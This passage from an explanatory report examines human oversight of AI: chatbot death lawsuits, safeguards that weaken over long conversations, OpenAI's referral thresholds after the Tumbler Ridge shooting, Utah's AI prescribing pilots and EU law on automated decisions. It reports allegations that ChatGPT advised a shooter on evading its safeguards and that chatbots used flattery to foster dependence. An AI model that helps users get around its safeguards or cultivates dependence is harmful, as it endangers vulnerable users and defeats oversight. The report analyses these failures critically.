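Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters, which can act as friends or romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) summarises the court records.

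In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction matters for human oversight because a company may have a free-speech defence for what its chatbot says, but would find it much harder to defend the lack of a reporting tool that way.

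The ruling only allowed Garcia's case to continue, and the parties then settled on terms that are not on the court docket. The case ended in October 2026 with a dismissal that bars her from bringing the same claims again. Another family's case in Texas ended the same way that month. A plaintiff in New York described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with many claimants. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court ruling that held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

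Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points to weak revenue as well as the lawsuits. Anyone who discovers a harm later may find little money left to claim. No trial took place that could have shown the public what the company's staff knew about the children using the app.

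Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and the other eight in October, accusing it of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court had ruled on these suits by late October.

### Long conversations and dependence

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. aggregoctt's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* quotes the company's explanation that a model may correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages "it might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". It also reports the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That total is hard to interpret on its own because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

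A language model bases each reply on its training and the conversation so far. In a short exchange, the training has a strong influence. After hundreds of messages, the conversation contains many examples of how the chatbot has responded to this user, and the model tends to continue the pattern. If earlier replies accepted a user's claim to be writing a story, or agreed that nobody else understood them, later replies are more likely to do the same. This general explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for any one death.

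Classifiers that judge messages one at a time have a similar difficulty, because signs of danger may be spread across many messages that each look ordinary. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" to help its models respond to risks that become clear only over time.

OpenAI's tests suggest that it has made progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In a separate set of long conversations, its latest models were more than 95% reliable. If that means one hard conversation in twenty goes wrong, and each is independent, a user who has 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one bad response. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to cause failures, so the rate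 in ordinary use should be much lower, but that lower rate may not apply to a person who returns to the chatbot every night during a crisis.

One of the newest lawsuits concerns events after these improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told KQED's Nisa Khan that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe someone with a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). No court has tested the family's claims.

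Emotional dependence weakens the other safeguards. A user who prefers the chatbot to other people has longer conversations, in which the model is less reliable, and has fewer friends who might notice that something is wrong. They may also ignore a helpline because they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Cutting off the conversation could remove the only support they feel they have. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

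Dependence can also be good for business, since a lonely user may talk to a chatbot for hours. The states suing OpenAI allege that it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI has trained its newer models to encourage relationships with real people. Its automated scoring rated 97% of GPT-5's responses acceptable on hard tests of emotional reliance, up from 50%.

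### The Tumbler Ridge decision

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police about it until after the shooting.

The first layers of protection had worked. OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that its automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The Logic, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that her messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting Canadian police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

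*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) gives the company's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An attack more than seven months away is hardly imminent, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. If they did, the rule was at fault. Requiring imminence is sensible when deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but it excludes someone who is thinking about violence and has not chosen a date.

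A ban is also a poor response to a person who may be dangerous. It stops the chatbot from helping them, but the company can no longer see what they are planning unless it detects that they have opened another account. The overseers had the power to act and a good deal of information, but they lacked an option between closing the account and calling the police, such as asking a specialist in violent behaviour to assess the case.

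OpenAI later added something like this. Mental health and behavioural experts now help review difficult cases, and the criteria allow for users who do not mention a target, a method or a time. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's messages to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the Canadian government also asked OpenAI to re-examine a year of flagged messages, and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute's experts to assess the new procedures.

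In September an American magazine described alleged chats in which ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not describe its sources, so these chats are weak evidence of what reviewers saw in June 2025. No one can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack.

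A simple calculation suggests that the old threshold was too high. Suppose a killing does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary police inquiry, and the police would prevent one in ten of the killings they are warned about. A referral is then worthwhile if the user's chance of killing someone is above about 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and no reviewer can estimate such a small risk precisely, but a risk far too small to count as "credible and imminent" can still justify referring the user to the police.

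### More than a million people a week

The same calculation is much harder for everyone who uses a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people a week, or 190,000 a day.

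If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each person and worked 35 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 6,400 reviewers. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost about $390 million a year. That is a lot, but not obviously unaffordable for a company with 900 million users.

False alarms add to the work. The table is for a hypothetical classifier that detects 90% of the 1.35 million and mistakenly flags a small share of everyone else.

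| Share of other users flagged by mistake | People flagged each week | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 million | 12% | about 49,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 million | 57% | about 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.3 million | 93% | about 6,200 |

OpenAI compares detecting users in crisis to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same warning could apply to its own estimate of 0.15%. If that figure is the share of users its software flagged, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that about two-thirds of those flags were mistakes. But the software may also miss people who hide their distress.

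Reviewers would then have to find the people in immediate danger among the many who mention suicide. Suppose 1,350 of the 1.35 million, or one in 1,000, are in immediate danger. If reviewers recognised all of them but also misjudged 1% of the rest, they would raise about 13,500 unnecessary alarms, and about ten of every eleven interventions would reach someone who was not in immediate danger. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and judging a stranger's danger from text may be no easier.

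The work would also be hard on the reviewers. At ten minutes a case, each would read about 210 conversations a week, many of them about suicide. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said that viewing disturbing material had harmed their mental health. Employers can limit hours and rotate reviewers to other work, but they then need more reviewers. These measures also protect users, because a tired or numbed reviewer is more likely to dismiss the next case.

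### Who should find out?

People often confide in a chatbot because nobody else will hear about it. In 2025 many users objected to OpenAI's announcement that it might report threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. If people expect a police visit, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot can't then suggest help. A visit can also frighten someone in crisis, and officers in the United States have killed some of the people they came to check on. Telling a teenager's parent is usually gentler, but it can be dangerous if the parent is abusive.

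Confiding in a chatbot may itself help some users. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on existing users' accounts of their own experience and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people such chatbots help or harm overall. Still, the result is a reason not to have chatbots end the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide.

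The case for telling someone is that suicidal crises often pass, and a person who survives one may be glad that somebody broke their confidence. Therapists already face this conflict. They keep most of what patients say private, but since the 1970s California has required them to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, but a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text. OpenAI argues in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

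The more harm a mistaken response would do, the more evidence a company should need before acting. Showing a helpline message by mistake does almost no harm, so companies can show one at the slightest sign of trouble. Contacting someone by mistake does more harm. A trusted contact is a good compromise because the user has chosen the person and agreed to the arrangement in advance, though the loneliest users may have nobody to name. Sending the police by mistake does the most harm, and for suicidal users it should be a last resort when there is strong evidence of immediate danger. Threats to others justify acting on less evidence, because the possible victims never agreed to bear the risk for the sake of the user's privacy.

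Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. Companies could publish their thresholds for reporting users to police, how many people they report, and how many of those reports were mistaken. Users would then know what might happen before they decide to confide in a chatbot, and outsiders could judge whether the thresholds are reasonable. Transparency would not be enough by itself, since a company could publish a bad rule and still follow it.

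### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on crisis referrals and requires break reminders every three hours for users the company knows are children. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

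Neither law requires a person to read a flagged conversation or contact anyone outside the company. Reminders may not help much either, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urges the Canadian government to bring consumer chatbots under a wider law on online harm, citing Tumbler Ridge as one reason.

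From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Counting referrals would make more than 100 suggestions that one teenager seek help look like more than 100 successes. A better report would also count how many people kept returning in crisis after a referral and how often the company brought in a human.

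## Utah's AI prescriptions and the staged removal of doctors

ChatGPT answers people in crisis without anyone approving its replies first. Utah, by contrast, is phasing in AI that prescribes medicine. Doctors at first approve every prescription, then review them after the AI has issued them, and finally check only a sample. A system can go from having a doctor in the loop to being fully automated within a year or so.

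Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing can waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, to learn whether the rule should change. They can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the newest of these systems is a medical device that needed federal review before launch. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration had already signalled that it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot.

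### Nolla's acne prescriptions

The newest system is an app from Nolla Health, which began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 for adults in Utah who want a first prescription for acne. The AI examines pictures of the patient's face along with medical information, and picks from a list of preapproved treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

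News reports describe the stages differently from the state, whose account comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | News reports on Nolla | State's FAQ on pilots of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | One doctor, for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors |
| Review after issue | Daily, up to the 500th patient | Weekly, once doctors and AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops" |
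| Sampling | Weekly | Monthly, at least 10% of prescriptions |

A *hard stop* is a fact, such as pregnancy, that should make the AI refuse or refer the patient.

Daily review is close to being on the loop, because the doctor may still be able to stop the patient from using the cream. With weekly review, the patient has probably used the cream for days before a doctor looks at the prescription, so the system is fully automated and the doctor is auditing it.

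Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. That rate would pass the state's 95% threshold, but nearly 4 patients in 100 could then get a prescription that a doctor would have changed. Some of those changes would presumably be matters of preference.

### Doctronic's renewals

An older pilot, run by the company Doctronic, only renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials signed in October 2025, sets out the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks an electronic prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses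 and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor.

Under the agreement, a doctor would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. Doctors would then check 5–10% of renewals each month. But the initial list had 191 drugs, so the first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug, and the AI could have passed the first stage with hardly any patients on blood thinners. The state has since improved this rule by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

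Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the January launch. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

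The method behind the 97% figure favours the AI, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts. A second doctor might have raised new objections to the others. The second doctors dismissed about two-thirds of the first doctors' doubts, so doctors evidently disagree often. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard for judgement calls, but a poor one for clear mistakes such as overlooking a dangerous drug interaction.

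The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors were in much the same position as the officers at Minab, who may have seen only an outdated record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require Doctronic to have access to patients' existing health records. The state's slides list better requirements on records among its changes to the pilot. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has also started an independent evaluation.

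### What 100 or 500 patients can prove

Suppose that the AI makes an error in a share *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

After 100 patients without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, a result of what statisticians call the *rule of three*.

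Reviewers may have missed errors even when the record is clean. If they catch a share *h* of errors, the limit rises to 3/(*h·n*). The table also gives the chance that a serious error affecting one patient in 1,000 has not yet occurred. The last row combines Doctronic's original first two phases.

| Patients with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch 60% | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error has not yet occurred |
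|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% | 29% |

An error that kills one patient in 10,000 would probably not occur among 1,250 patients. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 cases with no such error found, or 50,000 if reviewers catch 60% of errors.

The true rates may be far below these limits, but the state's thresholds don't require doctors to agree with every prescription. With 95% agreement, doctors could object to 5 of the first 100 prescriptions. If all five were mistakes by the AI, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets stricter thresholds for a separate pilot for psychiatric renewals, requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists how often the AI and doctors agree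 as a benchmark but sets no threshold for it.

The ban on missed hard stops is strict, but meeting it may prove little if few patients should trigger one. Suppose 10 of the first 500 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, and the AI correctly stops all 10. Its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Reviewers thought 31% of Doctronic's clinical referrals to doctors were overly cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. That could spare patients a delay, but the earlier clean cases would be weak evidence about the extra approvals. Such a change should restart the count, at least for the affected medicines.

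Agreement rates are also a weak measure because a doctor who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time. Doctors in experiments often followed wrong advice from AI, so Utah should measure *h* by planting wrong recommendations, like the fake anomalies the EDPS recommends for other overseers. This would be safe while doctors must still approve each prescription in advance, because the company could block the planted ones before they reached a pharmacy. A second doctor would raise the catch rate from 60% to 84% if the two doctors' mistakes were independent, which is unlikely when both see the same photographs and answers.

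### Limiting the harm from each mistake

Utah also limits how much damage a mistake can do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It has to block or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable if most errors lead to irritated skin or a cream that doesn't work.

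The same rate would be much more worrying for Doctronic, whose drug list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing one for the wrong patient could cause serious bleeding, and wrongly withholding it could lead to a stroke. The agreement provides some protection, since pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. The list also excludes controlled substances, and the state has removed butalbital and flecainide. Outside testers still found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

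Requiring 250 prescriptions for every group of medicines therefore makes little sense. The state should decide what rate of serious error it would tolerate in each group, then calculate how many cases it needs. If it would accept one serious error in 1,000 for blood thinners, it needs 3,000 cases in which reviewers find no serious error, or 5,000 if the reviewers catch 60% of errors. For vitamin D, 250 may be plenty.

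### Access, cost and the doctors' objections

The case for the pilots is that many people struggle to see a doctor. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the company charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit. Nolla hopes dermatologists will have more time for complex patients, including those at risk of skin cancer.

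Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. But that 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals won't make it cheaper. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but had no robust evidence of benefits. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

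In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. The signers argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because a patient who keeps renewing may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused a day later. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI carries out such an assessment and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

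Doctronic's stronger reply is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and interactions may be more thorough than normal practice. The pilot should be compared with ordinary renewals, including their mistakes, just as a robotaxi should be compared with ordinary drivers. But that comparison requires data on how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and neither the board's letter nor the state's reply contained any.

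The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, objected in June to the plan to let the AI renew prescriptions without prior approval. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and asked for independent evidence before any such change. The rule of three supports this objection. A longer first stage would also take fairly little of doctors' time. If a doctor takes two minutes to check a renewal (an invented figure), 3,000 checks take 100 hours. Patients would have to wait for the doctor, but they would still avoid an appointment.

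### Consent and the name on the prescription

Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. These are good rules, but the disclosures required by the agreement don't include whether a doctor will check the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A patient who agreed to the AI while doctors were approving everything may not realise that the doctors have stopped. Companies should ask for consent again at each stage, and tell patients how many people have used the system and what errors reviewers have found.

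Consent is also weaker if the only alternative is a long wait. Patients in pilots like Nolla's can request a free video or phone consultation at any hour, which gives them a real choice as long as a doctor answers promptly.

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even when the AI has issued it alone. The state's FAQ describes this doctor as accountable for the order. But under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber if they had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means the name gives patients less assurance than they might expect.

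Patients can still sue, and a doctor who lent only a name could become a "moral crumple zone" in court, blamed for decisions the AI made. The company should therefore bear the cost. Doctronic reportedly accepts liability for its AI's decisions (Drug Topics, 2026). Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

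Companies in the pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves. Self-insurance is a weak safeguard when the company is a start-up, because it may go bankrupt, as Character Technologies did. The state should require outside insurance before it lets an AI prescribe alone.

### Who can bring the doctors back?

Doctronic needs the state's approval to move to lighter review, and the state can end a pilot at any time. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then automatically go back to approving every prescription. This is a good rule because patients get more protection before anyone has established who was at fault.

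It works only if the company hears about the harm. A patient with a bad reaction may go to an emergency room and never tell the company. Hospitals and pharmacists therefore need an easy way to report problems directly to the state.

Sampling can also be slow to detect a gradual decline. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors check 100 of them and catch 60% of the errors they see, and three detected errors in a month bring back full review. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of returning to full review in the first month is only 58%, and about 50 patients get a wrong prescription that month. At the old rate of 1%, the rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months.

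Whoever decides whether to restore full review will have some conflict of interest. The company would have to pay for more doctors. The state office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The licensing board's members belong to professions that could lose work to AI. The board can only advise at present, but the office has asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and the board's working group meets regularly with the office.

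Restoring review should be easier than relaxing it. The company, the office, the licensing division and the board could each be allowed to bring back full review for 30 days, while relaxing it again would require the office and the division to agree after an independent check. A false alarm would then take up a month of doctors' time, and a board acting only to protect its profession could not block the AI indefinitely.

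The doctors also have to be available. If each review takes two minutes, 1,000 prescriptions a week need about one full-time doctor, and 100,000 need about 95. A company that keeps only enough doctors to check a 10% sample could not suddenly review everything, and would have to turn most patients away. This would be a nuisance for someone with acne but could be dangerous for someone about to run out of a blood thinner. The state should therefore make companies show that they can call on enough doctors before it allows them to stop approving each prescription.

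## What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union has general rules on human oversight, whereas Utah decides company by company when doctors can stop approving an AI's prescriptions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, whether or not those people make the decisions.

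### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

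In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company can't automate first and wait for complaints.

Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. If any human act were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, a company could avoid the article by hiring someone to press a button. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines adopted in 2018. In their view, human involvement has to be *meaningful*, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Cigna's medical directors would have failed this test because, although they could refuse to sign a denial, they never saw the patient's records.

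Courts have applied similar reasoning to employers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human review Uber conducted before deactivating some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### The SCHUFA ruling

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court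 of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice considered three conditions.

- *There must be a decision.* The Court held that the term is broad enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay a loan.
- *It must be solely automated.* A program calculated the score from personal data, which nobody disputed.
- *It must significantly affect the person.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

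The score was itself a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion relies heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to give the applicant an explanation but couldn't, because it did not know SCHUFA's formula. SCHUFA knew the formula but would not have to explain anything to her.

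The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had violated Article 22, although Chiodo and colleagues write that the company had. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. Chiodo and colleagues also describe the bank as a human reviewer who had slipped into passing on the machine's output. That description fits the facts, but the Court did not examine how bank staff reviewed applications. It located the automated decision at an earlier stage, where no person was involved. Adding a clerk therefore does not help a bank unless the clerk's judgement makes the score less decisive.

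SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on what its clients do, because the same score can count as a decision when one bank uses it and as information when another does. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly". If a lender refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and 10% of those with high scores, it clearly relies on the score or on something very similar. At 60% and 40%, it is much harder to tell. Even the 98% might reflect careful staff who usually reach the same conclusion as the program. A regulator could check by looking at how the lender treated applicants with low scores but good evidence otherwise.

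Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have stayed outside Article 22 by having its system ask the bank questions during the calculation, such as whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. This would add human judgement, but clerks might then give identical applicants different scores, much as Kentucky judges differed over bail. It would be better to decide once, for all applicants, whether postcodes are relevant.

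### Proposed changes in the EU and new rules in Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would permit organisations to make solely automated decisions, but only on one of the three existing grounds. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that this abandons the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

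Rewording the ban as a permission matters less than it seems, because "only if" and "not unless" allow the same decisions, although a court might interpret a permission more generously than an exception to a ban. The proposal's more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender whose staff can assess applications struggles to argue that it needs to automate the decisions.

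The proposed changes to Article 22 may never happen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too. Parliament still had no position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

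Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and require organisations to consider how far profiling produced it. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company can automate other significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

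The British definition is clearer, but the country's new rules rely more on people to object. EU law requires a company to have one of three justifications before it automates a decision about anyone. In Britain, the main protection often comes after the decision and only helps people who use it, who may be few. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials. But a European company that relies on a contract or consent can also wait until somebody asks before providing human review.

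### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it, from its *deployer*, which uses it. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers must build safeguards into the system where this is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to take. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

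The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies each to an invented loan officer.

| What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do | What it could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories |
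| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice that they have accepted 50 scores without opening a file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "620" is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Grant a loan despite a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt automatic refusals after a faulty update |

The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness of the bias is a weak defence against it. Doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically still did worse when the advice was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier, whom Chiodo and colleagues cite, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a loan officer with two minutes per case may have no time to check the score, even if they know about automation bias.

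The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. If, for example, one person would confirm 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, two people working independently would both confirm only 4% of false matches and 81% of true ones. The rule prevents many wrongful stops but also loses some correct matches, which is worthwhile if a wrong match could lead to an arrest. Much of the benefit disappears if the second person sees the first one's answer, which is presumably why the Act requires separate verification. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

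Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. The Act does leave the choice of person to the deployer, but breaking Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. McClune's better point is that some companies bring back senior staff they had let go, as contractors who supervise the software that replaced them. These people have the competence, but they may not feel free to overrule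 the new system of a company that has already dismissed them once.

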